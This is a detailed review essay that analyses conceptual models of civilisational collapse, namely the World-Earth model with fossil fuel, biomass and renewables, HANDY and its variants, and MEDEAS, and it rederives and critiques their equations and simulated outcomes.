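Each run starts with 162 million people, $323 billion of capital and a forested planet with 2,915 GtC in its plants and soils. The runs leave out the direct services of nature, so well-being depends only on consumption. Two constants, aF and aB, set how productively people exploit fossil fuel and biomass. Nitzbon and colleagues kept aF at 24.9, because that value roughly reproduces the actual speed of fossil-fuel extraction over the past 250 years, and varied only aB.

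| | Fossil fuel only | Light biomass use | Heavy biomass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| aF | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| aB | 0 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Biomass share of energy at the start | none | about 15% | about a third |
| Biomass overtakes fossil fuel | never | after about 500 years | after about 350 years |
| People in the end | slow extinction | about 10 billion | none |
| Land in the end | forest | forest | desert |

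When society uses only fossil fuel, population and capital grow fast, peak after about 300 years, and then shrink slowly. After 2,000 years the fuel is almost gone, and Nitzbon and colleagues describe the population as "close to extinction". Well-being hardly changes after the early boom. The planet stays well forested because plants and soils absorb most of the carbon from the burned fuel. Nitzbon and colleagues also tried other values of aF, and emissions never turned the land into a desert.

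Light biomass use changes little in the first 500 years, except that population and capital are somewhat higher. Biomass then becomes the main source of energy, and the population levels off at about 10 billion, with about $2,500 of capital per person. People still burn all the fossil fuel, because nothing in the model's economy makes them stop without a policy such as a ban or a tax.

With heavy biomass use, population, capital and output again grow fast and then decline at a slowing rate until about year 800. The decline then speeds up because the biosphere has collapsed, and within about 200 years all three are very low. The survivors live on the remaining fossil fuel until it runs out.

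### Why the fossil-fuel society declines slowly

The slow decline follows from Nitzbon and colleagues' equations, though they don't derive it. After the boom, well-being stays close to the break-even level of $756 a year. People consume three-quarters of output, so output per person is 756 / 0.75, or about $1,008. They invest the other quarter. Capital is steady when this investment replaces the 10% of capital that wears out each year, which happens at 0.25 × 1,008 / 0.1, or about $2,520 per person.

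Without biomass, the model's formula for output reduces to:

Y = yE × aF^0.2 × G^0.4 × (P × K)^0.4

Here G is the remaining fuel, P the population, K the capital and yE the output per unit of energy. Putting in Y = 1,008 × P and K = 2,520 × P leaves P on one side and P^0.8 on the other, so P^0.2 is proportional to G^0.4. Raising both sides to the fifth power gives:

P ≈ 10,430 × G² (with G in GtC)

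Each person needs about 0.17 tonnes of carbon in fuel a year, so extraction is also proportional to G², at about 0.0000018 × G² GtC a year. When half the fuel is gone, the population and its yearly fuel use have both fallen to a quarter of their earlier levels, so halving the remaining fuel takes twice as long as the first halving.

| Years from the start | Fuel left, GtC | Population | Yearly extraction, GtC | Yearly population decline |
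|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 23.5 billion | 4.0 | 0.54% |
| 373 | 750 | 5.9 billion | 1.0 | 0.27% |
| 1,118 | 375 | 1.5 billion | 0.25 | 0.13% |
| 2,610 | 188 | 370 million | 0.06 | 0.07% |

The table assumes that the population has already grown to match the full deposit, but the actual run starts with 162 million people. Solving the equations step by step gives a peak of about 15 billion around year 260, when more than three-quarters of the fuel is still in the ground. Growth stops because crowding has lowered well-being to the break-even level. The deposit is half empty by about year 470. Even when the population is shrinking fastest, at about 0.4% a year, well-being is only about 8% below break-even.

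An earlier run in Nitzbon's thesis allows a check on the derivation. Fossil productivity in that run was a fifth of the later value, so the fuel should take five times as long to halve, or about 1,860 years. Nitzbon reported that it halved after about 2,000 years, including the first few hundred, when the population was still growing.

"Close to extinction" is a loose description. At year 2,000 the equations give about 600 million people, more than the world's population in the Middle Ages, though the number looks tiny on a graph scaled to 25 billion. About 15% of the fuel is also left. The population tends towards zero and would fall to a million after some 57,000 years, but the equations give no date for extinction.

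Whether each halving takes longer than the last depends on the exponents. Nitzbon and colleagues gave labour, capital and the energy stock an exponent of 0.4 each, which makes larger populations more productive, on the view that they trade more widely. With 0.3 for labour and capital, as in the farming model, the population would be proportional to G instead of G², and fuel and population would both halve at regular intervals. Neither version has a sudden break. World3's industry falls within decades because investment there is limited to what remains after other spending, whereas people in the World-Earth model always invest a quarter of output.

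### Two populations added together

When people use both sources, the same steps give:

P ≈ 419 × (aB × L² + aF × G²)

L is the carbon in plants and soils. The population is in effect the sum of a group that lives on biomass and a group that lives on fuel. The second group disappears as the fuel runs out, and the first remains as long as L lasts.

With light biomass use, 10 billion people need about 4,400 GtC of land carbon, about 50% more than the initial 2,915 GtC. To reach that level, the land has to absorb nearly all the carbon in the fossil deposit. If land carbon stayed at its initial level, the formula would give a population of only about 4.5 billion.

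At break-even well-being, the yearly harvest is 0.17 tonnes per person in the biomass group, regardless of the amount of fossil fuel. Fossil fuel therefore protects the model's forest only temporarily, because the population grows until it has used up the extra energy. Gradual depletion hardly raises the harvest, because the population shrinks along with the fuel.

If all the fuel suddenly vanished at the population peak in the run with heavy biomass use, however, the same number of people would roughly double their biomass harvest. In the model, people could therefore harvest the forest more heavily when fuel runs out, but only if fuel disappears faster than the population can fall. None of the three runs tests that case.

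### How burned fuel makes heavy harvesting fatal

Even if the loss of fuel doesn't raise the harvest, the carbon that the fuel leaves behind pushes the heavily harvested land over its threshold.

For his thesis, Nitzbon simulated a society with a biomass productivity of about 3.7 on the scale used here, well above the 2.8 of the later run. Without fossil fuel, the population settled at about 11 billion and the biosphere survived, but adding fossil fuel made the biosphere collapse. Nitzbon also found that the highest safe biomass productivity falls as total emissions rise. A society with a productivity of 2.8 would therefore presumably have lasted if it had not used fossil fuel.

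Burned carbon has this effect because it increases the amount of carbon on land. Regrowth per tonne of land carbon depends only on the carbon in the air, which determines the temperature and how much carbon is available to plants. If more carbon is in circulation and the air holds the same amount as before, the land must hold more. More land carbon supports a larger population, and the harvest grows with the square of land carbon (L). With heavy biomass use, people take about 0.06% of the land's carbon a year when it holds 2,915 GtC and about 0.08% when it holds 4,000 GtC, though each tonne regrows no faster. When regrowth can't keep up with the harvest, the extra carbon goes into the air and warms the planet.

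Warming then replaces harvesting as the main cause of loss. The table applies the published carbon constants to a planet whose air and ocean are in balance and which has about 500 GtC of fuel left, roughly the amount at year 800.

| Land carbon, GtC | Air carbon, GtC | Natural yearly change in land carbon | Yearly harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 600 | +0.14% | 0.07% |
| 3,000 | 800 | +0.06% | 0.06% |
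| 2,500 | 1,000 | −0.19% | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | −0.56% | 0.04% |
| 1,500 | 1,400 | −1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | −1.6% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 1,800 | −2.2% | 0.01% |

Near 3,000 GtC, regrowth and harvest almost cancel out, so land carbon can change very slowly for centuries. At lower levels, the land loses carbon even without a harvest, and each loss warms the air and speeds up the next. By 2,000 GtC, natural losses are 14 times the harvest, and ending the harvest could no longer stop the decline. The biomass group shrinks even faster than land carbon, L, because halving L cuts the group to a quarter of its size.

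The acceleration is more reliable than the point at which it starts. As in the farming runs, the land is hardier with the printed constants than in the published simulations. With those constants, the equations have a steady state even at a productivity of 2.8, with about 22 billion people and 4,300 GtC on land. The threshold between safe and fatal harvesting therefore depends on small differences in rounding.

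### Why incomes give no warning

According to Nitzbon and colleagues, nobody could have predicted the collapse from population, capital and output alone, because for the first 800 years these develop in much the same way as in the run with light biomass use, where society survives. Figures per person are even less informative, since after the boom consumption stays near $756, output near $1,008 and capital near $2,520 in both runs. Total population falls in both runs as the fossil fuel that supported part of it runs out.

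Land carbon and temperature differ between heavy and light biomass use. With heavy use, the land loses carbon and the planet warms continuously from about year 300 to year 800, in a long transient towards the desert state. With light use, the land gains carbon.

However, a fall in land carbon is an imperfect warning. In the less productive farming society, land carbon fell by about 180 GtC and then levelled off. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to see that the loss was continuing or know where the threshold was.

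Incomes might be a somewhat more useful signal in the real world than in the model, where they give no signal because population adjusts to them quickly and completely. Where births don't respond to income this way, poorer harvests could raise prices or lower consumption, though overshoot could delay the signal.

### Energy, technology and substitutes

Several assumptions affect how severe these results are. One is that output is strictly proportional to energy, so 1,500 GtC is enough for about 8.8 trillion person-years at the break-even level, however people spread them over time. If capital could replace some of the fuel, as in Solow's model, the same stock would last longer, so this assumption makes the fossil-fuel society shrink too fast.

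The low standard of living has the opposite effect. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) put that year's emissions at 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (10.4 GtC). That is about 1.3 tonnes of carbon per person, more than seven times what a person in the model needs. At the 2025 rate, 1,500 GtC would last 144 years, but modelled extraction never exceeds about 2.5 GtC a year. The decline is slow partly because fuel in the model supports a large, poor population, whereas the real economy has used much of its fuel to make people richer.

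The model holds productivity fixed, but in its equations higher productivity makes matters worse in the long run, as it did for the farming societies. If people got 10% more output from each unit of energy, the population at a given stock of fuel would be 61% larger and would use 46% more fuel. If efficiency rose by 0.1% a year forever, the population would eventually shrink by 0.3% a year, whereas without efficiency gains its decline keeps slowing and is below 0.1% a year by year 2,000.

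A 22% gain in output per unit of energy would also raise the harvest in the society with light biomass use to the level that destroys the other society. If the population stayed constant instead, using energy more efficiently would make the fuel last longer and reduce the harvest.

The model also treats fossil fuel and biomass as perfect substitutes. With light biomass use, this makes the transition too easy, because wood and crops can do everything that coal and oil did, including making steel and fertiliser. With heavy use, it lets people survive after the biosphere has collapsed. The formula gives around 1.7 billion people still living on fossil fuel in year 1,000, when there are practically no plants left to eat. If the model required food to come from the land, these people would die too. The run without biomass use goes to the other extreme, because people get no energy from the forests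 around them. Nitzbon and colleagues call that run "not very realistic", because people would certainly harvest biomass, as they always have.

None of the three societies has wind, solar or any other lasting source of energy apart from biomass, which makes extinction more likely in every case. Nitzbon described a fuller version of the model with renewable energy but did not simulate it. The fossil-fuel run can therefore show how a population would dwindle without such a source, but not that depletion would end a real civilisation.

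### Climate, plants and institutions

In the published runs, warming harms plants but never directly harms people or their capital. Nitzbon's fuller equations include terms for both kinds of damage, but set them to zero. Giving them positive values would reduce the population but could protect the biosphere. If warming raised the model's death rate by 20% at every level of well-being, the break-even level would rise to about $840. The same stocks would then support 27% fewer people, who would harvest 19% less. Once the land had become a desert, the extra deaths would only end the civilisation sooner.

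The later *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) includes such damage in a different way. It divides the world into two regions, each with its own population and capital, and links them through a shared environmental burden such as climate change. It includes a direct climate impact and a climate threshold, and varies the strength of the impact. Having two regions also makes it possible to model migration, which a model with a single population can't represent.

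The model's most doubtful assumption about nature concerns how much carbon the land absorbs. In the model, extra carbon in the air speeds up photosynthesis, and shortages of water or nitrogen never limit this effect. The land therefore takes up most of the emissions in the fossil-fuel run. Nitzbon acknowledged that this looks questionable, because in reality about 40–60% of emitted carbon dioxide has stayed in the air, and land and ocean have absorbed comparable amounts of the rest.

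Recent measurements also count against such a strong response. The land's carbon uptake has been roughly flat since 2000 although emissions have grown, and it fell sharply in 2024, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that uptake has since returned to its former level.

Weaker carbon uptake by the land would affect the forest as well as the temperature. If the land had stayed at 2,915 GtC while people burned all the fuel, the air would have ended up with about 1,030 GtC. The modelled forest starts to shrink when the air holds about 740 GtC, even if no one harvests it. The fossil-fuel society therefore keeps its forest only because the land absorbs emissions fast enough. With weaker uptake, its emissions alone might have turned the planet into a desert. The model also omits the deep ocean,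 which would counter this effect by removing carbon from the air over many centuries. Nitzbon suggested adding it.

The model leaves out wars, governments and changes of values, which could alter the results in either direction. It is hard to imagine a population shrinking for 2,000 years without a war or a breakdown of trade, so the slow decline may be smooth largely because the model has no politics. But governments could limit harvests, leave fuel in the ground or encourage smaller families, and any of these would make a biosphere collapse less likely in the model. Nitzbon and colleagues proposed adding separate regional societies, with warfare and varying degrees of political order.

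Donges and colleagues set out a similar research programme. They ask, for example, how extreme weather might change public opinion and lead countries to ratify climate treaties, which would then alter the climate. They don't recommend World-Earth models for detailed climate projections or for calculating the best economic policy, since other kinds of model already do this.

### What the authors concluded

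The third run ends with people surviving on fuel in a desert. Nitzbon and colleagues called this unrealistic because the model ignores that the biosphere produces oxygen and does not include renewable energy. They also pointed out that biomass productivity is fixed only in the simulation, and that policy could change the conditions it represents.

They concluded that neither fossil fuel nor biomass is likely to support several billion people sustainably. They thought that, apart from lower demand for energy, only extensive use of renewable energy could support a well-developed global society.

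The first part of this conclusion is hard to square with the run with light biomass use, which ends with about 10 billion people living on biomass indefinitely. However, those people are very poor, and their number depends on the land absorbing an implausibly large amount of carbon. The second part may well be right, but it goes beyond what the simulations tested, because none of them included renewable energy.

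## HANDY: renewable and non-renewable resources in one small model

The World-Earth model's results might depend on its particular equations, so it helps to compare them with those of a model built on different principles. HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) has no carbon cycle, and its first version lumped fossil fuel together with forests and wind. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, offered it as a general explanation of why civilisations fall, with overuse of nature and inequality as two possible causes. A version from September 2026 leaves out inequality and gives fossil fuel a separate stock.

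### Overuse of nature

The 2014 model has four stocks: commoners, who do all the work; elites, who live on what the commoners produce; nature; and stored wealth. Time runs in years, and nature can grow to at most 100 units:

- change in commoners = births − deaths
- change in elites = births − deaths
- change in nature = 0.01 × nature × (100 − nature) − δ × commoners × nature
- change in wealth = δ × commoners × nature − consumption

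The harvest rate δ is the share of nature that one worker takes in a year. As in Brander and Taylor's Easter Island model, the same work brings in less when nature is depleted, but in HANDY people can store a surplus and live on it later. In most runs, the birth rate is 3% a year. The death rate is 1% a year while people receive a full subsistence wage, and it rises towards 7% when stored wealth is too low to provide that wage.

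Motesharrei and colleagues first ran the model without elites and raised the harvest rate step by step. The second column of the table follows from their formula for the population that nature can support indefinitely.

| Harvest rate, compared with the best rate | Population that nature can support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | levels off |
| 2.5 times | 48,000 | overshoots, swings and settles |
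| 4 times | 32,800 | endless booms and collapses |
| 5.5 times | 24,800 | nature, wealth and people all fall to zero |

Stored wealth makes the overshoot worse because it lets the population keep growing for decades after the harvest from nature has dwindled. When the wealth runs out, there are far more people than the harvest can feed.

Motesharrei and colleagues considered the irreversible collapse in the last row an important feature that similar models lacked. In their equation, however, nature can get extremely close to zero without reaching it. Shillor and Ali Kadhim (2023) proved this in *Analysis and simulations of the HANDY model with social mobility* for a later version with the same kind of equation for renewable nature. The zero must therefore come from the computation, which used one-year steps and numbers of limited precision. In a rough solution of the exact equations, nature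 shrinks to around 10⁻⁴⁰ of its capacity and then regrows within two centuries, while some 200 people are still alive. The equations themselves produce another cycle, but it is reasonable to call the collapse irreversible because no real forest could recover from so little.

### Inequality

To test the effect of inequality, Motesharrei and colleagues took the first society in the table, which harvests at the best rate, and added a tiny elite whose members each consume 100 times as much as a commoner. For about 500 years the run looks the same as it did without the elite. The elite then grows large enough to affect the outcome. The commoners starve, the elite dies out after them because nobody is left to work, and nature recovers fully.

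This happens because the two classes' populations stop growing at different levels of wealth. The commoner population stops growing when each commoner gets two-thirds of the subsistence wage. At that point each elite person gets 67 times the subsistence wage, so the elite population keeps growing by 2% a year. The run starts with 0.001 elite people, and at that rate there are about 22 after 500 years. Together they consume as much as 2,200 commoners.

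Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, proved that this outcome doesn't depend on the chosen parameter values. If the elite always grows at least as fast as the commoners, and still grows when the commoners have stopped, the number of commoners per elite person can only fall, and both classes eventually die out. The proof holds even if harvest rates, regrowth and the degree of inequality change over time. It no longer applies if enough of the elite lose their status. Akhavan and Yorke added this downward mobility to the model and found that it can produce a lasting society. They mention inheritance by the eldest son as one way real societies have kept their elites small.

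Motesharrei and colleagues also found a lasting society with milder inequality, in which elites consume ten times as much as commoners. Commoners' birth and death rates are both 6.5% a year, so they live about 15 years on average. The elite birth rate must also be set exactly to suit the commoners'. If it were 2.1% a year instead of 2%, the elite would still be growing when the commoners had stopped, and there would be no steady state.

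Inequality can therefore destroy a society in HANDY without damage to nature, but only if the rich multiply and rarely become poor. This assumption is doubtful for the modern world, where rich countries have lower birth rates.

### Criticism and a narrower claim

Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019) recount in *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* that many readers took the division into classes as a political statement and criticised the study heavily. NASA had partly funded the study, and after media reports credited it to the agency, NASA announced that it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the work.

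Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their model. Inequality stays fixed throughout a run. They assumed that better technology encourages enough extra consumption to cancel out its savings. They also treated fossil fuel, forests and sunlight as a single stock that regrows, so this version cannot show what happens when fuel runs out.

Their historical examples are also weak. They cited Easter Island as a collapse through overuse, which the genome evidence contradicts, and the Maya as a collapse through inequality, but they did not fit the model to either case. As late as 2023, Shillor and Ali Kadhim wrote that whether the model could fit historical collapses was of considerable interest.

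In 2014, Motesharrei and colleagues thought the unequal society came closest to today's world. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024), which Patry, Morel and colleagues wrote with Kalnay and Rivas, limits HANDY to societies that farm but do not yet use fossil fuel. It also tests the model with random shocks. Small shocks hardly change where a society ends up, and Patry and colleagues argue that large ones are rare.

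### A separate stock of fuel

Grammaticos and colleagues had simplified HANDY to a single class in 2019. They counted fuel as part of the reserves that people start with, so nobody had to work to extract it. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, Badoual, Grammaticos, Plaszczynski and Willox gave fuel its own equation. Here x is the number of people, y is nature, z is stored reserves and w is fuel:

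- change in x = A × x
- change in y = y × (C − y) − h × x × y / (x + y)
- change in z = h × x × y / (x + y) + g × x × w / (x + w) − B × x
- change in w = −g × x × w / (x + w)

C is nature's capacity, and B is consumption per person. The extraction coefficient h is the most that one person can harvest when nature is plentiful, and g is the corresponding maximum for fuel. The population growth rate A depends on reserves per person. It is zero when reserves are about 0.55 per person, and below that level the population shrinks at a rate of up to 2 per unit of time.

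The units are arbitrary. The population grows at a rate of at most 1 per unit of time, so if this maximum represents 3% a year, a time unit is about 33 years.

If a population lasts, it ends up with no fuel and with

- nature: y = C + B − h
- people: x = (C + B − h) × (h − B) / B

Both are positive only if B < h < C + B. The first half of this condition means that a person must be able to harvest more than they consume. The second half means that people must not take more from each unit of nature than it can regrow. (The state must also be stable, which adds further conditions.)

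With a capacity of 1, an extraction coefficient of 1 and consumption of 0.6, nature settles at 0.6 and the population at 0.4. The harvest is then 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.24, which equals both nature's regrowth (0.6 × 0.4) and total consumption (0.6 × 0.4). Raising the extraction coefficient to 1.1 increases the population only slightly, to 0.42, but raising it to 1.5 reduces the population to 0.15.

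These formulas don't include the initial amount of fuel or the speed of its extraction, so a planet with ten times as much fuel has the same lasting state. The extra fuel may still affect whether the population ever reaches that state.

Shillor and Ali Kadhim had also separated fuel from renewable nature, and reported that using fuel more slowly led to a much larger lasting population. But the rate of fuel use does not appear in their formulas for the steady state either, so their simulations may not have reached that state.

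### Fuel as a delay

The table lists the main runs, all with a capacity of 1. Where consumption varies with reserves, the table gives the value at which the population is constant. The lasting states come from the formulas above.

| Consumption B | Extraction h | Lasting state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | none | people die out |
| 1.05 | 1 | none | people die out very slowly |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 people, 0.6 nature | settles there |
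| 1 | 1.9 | 0.09 people, 0.1 nature | reserves run out, then it settles there |
| 1.22 | 2.13 | 0.07 people, 0.09 nature, but unstable | endless booms and near-collapses |
| 1.67 | 2.5 | 0.08 people, 0.17 nature | people and nature vanish, fuel remains |
| 1 | 2 | none | people and nature vanish, fuel remains |

In the first run, each person consumes 1.5 but can harvest at most 1 from nature, and fuel makes up the difference. When Badoual and colleagues tripled the initial fuel, the population peaked higher and lasted longer, but it still died out. They found that with much more fuel, people could appear to have reached a steady state.

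In that false steady state, while fuel is plentiful, each person gets 1 unit from fuel and 0.5 from nature per time unit, and population and nature both stay at 0.5. The population then uses half a unit of fuel per time unit, so every extra unit of fuel postpones the end by about two time units, or some 65 years on the scale above. During that time, no one could tell from population, consumption or nature that the society depends on a dwindling stock.

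How fast people die out depends on the ratio of their consumption to what they can harvest. At a ratio of 1.05, the population eventually shrinks by about 10% per time unit, halving every seven time units. At 1.5, it halves roughly once per time unit. People in HANDY keep consuming more than nature can supply until nobody is left, whereas the decline of the World-Earth population that lives on fuel alone keeps slowing.

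### A lasting state that people never reach

The most surprising run has an extraction coefficient of 2.5. It meets all the conditions for a stable, lasting population, yet people die out before the fuel is gone, and nature also falls to zero. In the run with a coefficient of 2, which Badoual and colleagues present as similar, h exactly equals C + B, so no lasting state exists. Only the 2.5 run therefore shows a society collapsing when it could have lasted.

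Tonnelier (2023), in *Sustainability or societal collapse*, had found something similar in the original HANDY model, where the same society can reach either a lasting state or an endless cycle of booms and collapses, depending on its starting point.

In both runs, nature stays at zero until the end, at time 50. This seems to contradict Badoual and colleagues' own analysis. They derived that nature must eventually rebound from zero once people are gone.

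The extraction formula causes this. When the population x is much larger than the remaining nature y, x / (x + y) is close to 1, and people extract nature at a proportional rate of about h per time unit, however few of them remain. If h is greater than C, nature then shrinks at a proportional rate of h − C, which is 1.5 in the first run. The numerical method is not the cause, because it multiplies nature by a positive number at every step and so never makes it zero.

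Nature recovers if people decline faster than it does, which depends on fuel. Without fuel and reserves, people die at a rate of 2, faster than nature shrinks, so the pressure eases and nature regrows. With plenty of fuel per survivor, people and nature can shrink together at a rate of about 1.47, with some 72 people per unit of nature in the model's units. In the run with a coefficient of 2, they can shrink together at about 0.7, and the leftover fuel keeps people alive just long enough to destroy nature. In the run with a coefficient of 1.9, the fuel runs out early enough for nature to recover.

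The predicted rebound comes from a tiny constant, ε, that Badoual and colleagues add to x + y to avoid dividing by zero. Once the population falls below ε, its effect on nature disappears. Badoual and colleagues do not give the value of ε. If it were 10⁻¹², the population in the first run would take about 17 time units to fall from 0.1 to that level, and nature would take another 30 or so to regrow, so the rebound would probably come after the run had ended. If 0.1 stands for a billion people, one person is 10⁻¹⁰, so by then far less than one person would be left.

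This joint extinction is a weak basis for conclusions about real forests. Badoual and colleagues took their harvest formula from the ecologist C. S. Holling's work on predators, but in Holling's version the harvest levels off only when prey is abundant. When few predators survive, they take hardly any prey, and nature always rebounds. The same happens with the simpler harvest formula in the 2014 and 2019 models. The finding that fuel lets a population overshoot is more robust, because it requires only that people multiply while fuel supplements their harvest.

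### Damage that nature does not recover from

Badoual and colleagues next let the population reduce nature's capacity through building and pollution:

C = 1 / (1 + f × population)

The constant f sets how much harm each person does. The society with an extraction coefficient of 1.9 still settles if capacity recovers when the population falls, even after a delay of 2.5 to 5 time units. At f = 0.5, it dies out if capacity stays at its lowest level forever.

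This is because a population can last only if capacity stays above h − B. That threshold is 0.9 for this society, so the society can't survive a permanent loss of more than a tenth of its capacity. The more modest society from the worked example can lose up to 60%, and it dies out only when f is above about 1.5. The paper's abstract calls collapse inevitable after permanent damage, which overstates what its own runs show.

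In *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse*, Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage (2025) made climate change the source of the damage by adding a simple climate model to the 2014 version of HANDY, leaving out unequal pay. They ran 648 combinations of parameters over 1,000 years from 1850. In every run with emissions above zero, the population peaked around 2100 and fell below one person between 2394 and 2850. Ecosystems that tolerated more warming delayed extinction but led to more total warming, because people kept emitting for longer.

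Emissions in this model depend on stored wealth, and it has no fuel deposit that could run out, so it can't show whether depletion would stop the warming in time. Savitsky and colleagues did not calibrate it to data either.

### Late rescue

Badoual and colleagues also tested whether people could still avert the collapse once it was under way. They took the run with an extraction coefficient of 2.5 and intervened at time 13:

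- Cutting extraction to 1.4 saved nature but not people, who still consumed more than they could harvest.
- Cutting extraction to 1.4 and consumption to 1 saved both. By the formulas, the population settles at 0.24 and nature at 0.6.

In the run with a coefficient of 2, where consumption was already 1, cutting extraction to 1.2 at time 11 was enough. The population first fell further than it would have without the cut, which gave nature time to recover.

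Badoual and colleagues interpret lower consumption as less spending on services such as health, education and security, since people can't eat less than they need. They accept that this might mean hardship or death for a generation or more. In the run with a coefficient of 2.5, a slightly later intervention or a slightly smaller cut in extraction would have failed.

In a final test, the rescued society returned at time 60 to its old extraction and consumption, which had destroyed a society with plenty of fuel, and it survived. The formulas imply that its population would fall to about 0.08, a third of the rescued level. Badoual and colleagues explain that there was no second boom because the population was already small and the fuel was gone.

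## Adding renewable energy, and how much fossil fuel is left

In Badoual and colleagues' model, the collapsing society can be saved only if people harvest and consume less. Another option is to replace fossil fuel with an energy source other than biomass. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) adds renewable energy to the World-Earth model and searches for policies that would bring the world safely through the transition.

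### Knowledge that grows with use

The extension has one new stock, S, which stands for people's knowledge of how to produce renewable energy. R is the yearly output of that energy, and the other letters have the same meaning as in the original model:

- change in S = R − 0.02 × S
- R = aR × S² × (P × K)^0.4 / (aB × L² + aF × G² + aR × S²)^0.8

People learn by producing, and they forget 2% of what they know each year. If production stopped, half the knowledge would be gone after 35 years. With twice the knowledge, the same workers and machines produce 32% more renewable energy, so each unit costs 24% less. Solar panel prices have fallen by a similar amount, roughly 20% with each doubling of total production.

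The simulation starts in 2000 with six billion people and 1,125 GtC of fossil fuel. The printed constants imply that fossil fuel then supplies 78% of energy, biomass 21% and renewables 0.5%. If a unit of knowledge is one gigajoule of past renewable output, as in related models, people gain about 2.7 billion units in the first year and forget 10 billion, so knowledge shrinks at first unless policy supports it. More capital and less remaining fossil fuel both raise renewable output later, but by then people may have forgotten much of the renewable technology.

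Once renewables become widespread, they also protect the forest. Under the model's equations, if renewables grow to supply 90% of energy while population and capital stay the same, total energy use rises by 58%, but fossil fuel use and biomass harvest each fall by 84%. In the original model, fossil fuel reduced pressure on the forest only until the deposit ran down.

### Policies that reached a lasting state

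Strnad and colleagues limited carbon in the air to 345 GtC above its pre-industrial level and required consumption to stay above $7,850 per person a year. At each step, a computer program could apply any combination of a carbon tax, a subsidy for renewables, and nature protection, which restricts land use.

The program started with no knowledge of the model. It tried policies in up to 10,000 simulated histories, each of up to 500 years, and received a reward for keeping the world within the limits. It eventually found paths to a state that stays within the limits even after all policies end.

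In the successful paths, nature protection applies throughout and the subsidy most of the time. The carbon tax starts only after a delay and ends once renewables have become much cheaper. An earlier tax would push consumption below the limit, partly because of where the limit is set. People in the model start out consuming $7,850 each, which leaves no room for even a brief drop.

Earlier in its training, the program often dropped all policies between years 20 and 60. The world stayed within the limits for decades, then exceeded the carbon limit after year 100. The program learned to avoid this by making the mistake many times, which a real government can't do. Strnad and colleagues describe only the general pattern of success in this model, so their results show that the three policies together can be enough, but not that all three are necessary.

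In a simpler model that leaves out the fuel deposit, taxes and subsidies were not enough at first, so people also had to accept slower economic growth for a time. On some paths the world kept using fossil fuel and had to switch policies on and off forever. With the published constants, an unmanaged fossil economy in that model settles at 350 GtC of extra carbon, just above the limit.

The main weakness of these results is that nothing in the model limits the amount of renewable energy. When renewables supply nearly all energy, doubling population, capital and knowledge multiplies output by 2.3, and land, metals and sunlight never run short. The lasting state can therefore include endless growth, which is physically impossible.

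In another version of the model, Donges and colleagues divided the world into two regions with constant populations. Both regions switch from fossil fuel to renewables without any policy, because renewables become competitive. The sunnier South, which has less fossil fuel, switches first, and the North follows two decades later. Adding voters who can ban fossil fuel brings the switch forward only slightly. Whether renewables need help depends on how productive they are at the start. Donges and colleagues call their model a toy that can't predict real dates.

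### MEDEAS: renewables without a rescue

The model in *MEDEAS* (Capellán-Pérez, de Blas and colleagues, 2020) also includes renewables but ends in a crisis. It is much more detailed, with 35 economic sectors, 25 energy sources and technologies, and five forms of delivered energy: electricity, heat, solids, liquids and gases. Population follows a fixed path to about nine billion in 2100, so the model can show a fall in output but not an extinction.

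For each year, the model calculates how much of each form of energy people would need for output per person to grow by 2%, then compares this with supply. The most oil, gas and coal that people can extract in a year depends on how much is left. If liquid fuels fall 10% short of demand, output also falls about 10% short, even if electricity is plentiful. A shortage encourages people to save energy and switch to other forms, but they do so slowly.

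Capellán-Pérez and colleagues simulated four versions of a future in which current trends continue. World energy use starts at about 550 exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules) a year.

| Limits on energy | Climate damage | Energy use | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | more than five times as high by 2100 | grows by 2% a year |
| no | yes | peaks near 1,000 EJ, then falls to about 200 EJ | falling by 3.5% a year in 2100 |
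| yes | no | peaks, then falls by about 1% a year | hardly grows, then falls by about 2% a year after 2080 |
| yes | yes | peaks, then falls by about 2% a year | falling by 3% a year in 2100 |

Renewables supply 60–80% of energy by 2100 in the three runs with limits, but output per person ends below today's level. With energy limits alone, the economy stagnates for most of the century, mainly for lack of liquid fuel. Climate damage alone does more harm, with output declining by 3% a year. That is about twice as fast as the growth between 1979 and 2014, so it counts as a collapse. When both limits apply, the later decline is slightly slower than with climate damage alone, because people have burned less fuel.

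Capellán-Pérez and colleagues think that such a long recession would probably lead to conflict and might end modern civilisation. This is their own judgement, since the model does not include wars or governments. Demand for copper, nickel, silver, tin and several other metals could exceed supply by 2100, but this plays no part in the modelled crisis because metal shortages do not reduce output in the model.

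### Where the two models part

| | World-Earth model with renewables | MEDEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between forms of energy | perfect and immediate | slow, and the scarcest form limits output |
| Renewable technology | improves with use | stays at its current performance |
| Growth of solar and wind | no fixed limit | 10% a year |
| Total renewable energy | unlimited | limited by land and suitable sites |
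| Climate damage to the economy | none | cancels expected growth at 1.75 °C |
| Policy | chosen to stay within limits | current trends |

The two results don't contradict each other because the studies treat policy differently. Strnad and colleagues looked for any path that avoids disaster, while Capellán-Pérez and colleagues examined what happens if policies don't change.

The growth limit in MEDEAS has turned out to be too low. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues set it at 10% a year because they thought faster growth could not last. At that rate, solar power would have grown by a factor of 2.4 from 2015 to 2024. According to the energy think tank Ember, solar generation actually rose more than eightfold, from about 256 to 2,131 terawatt-hours, and wind power tripled.

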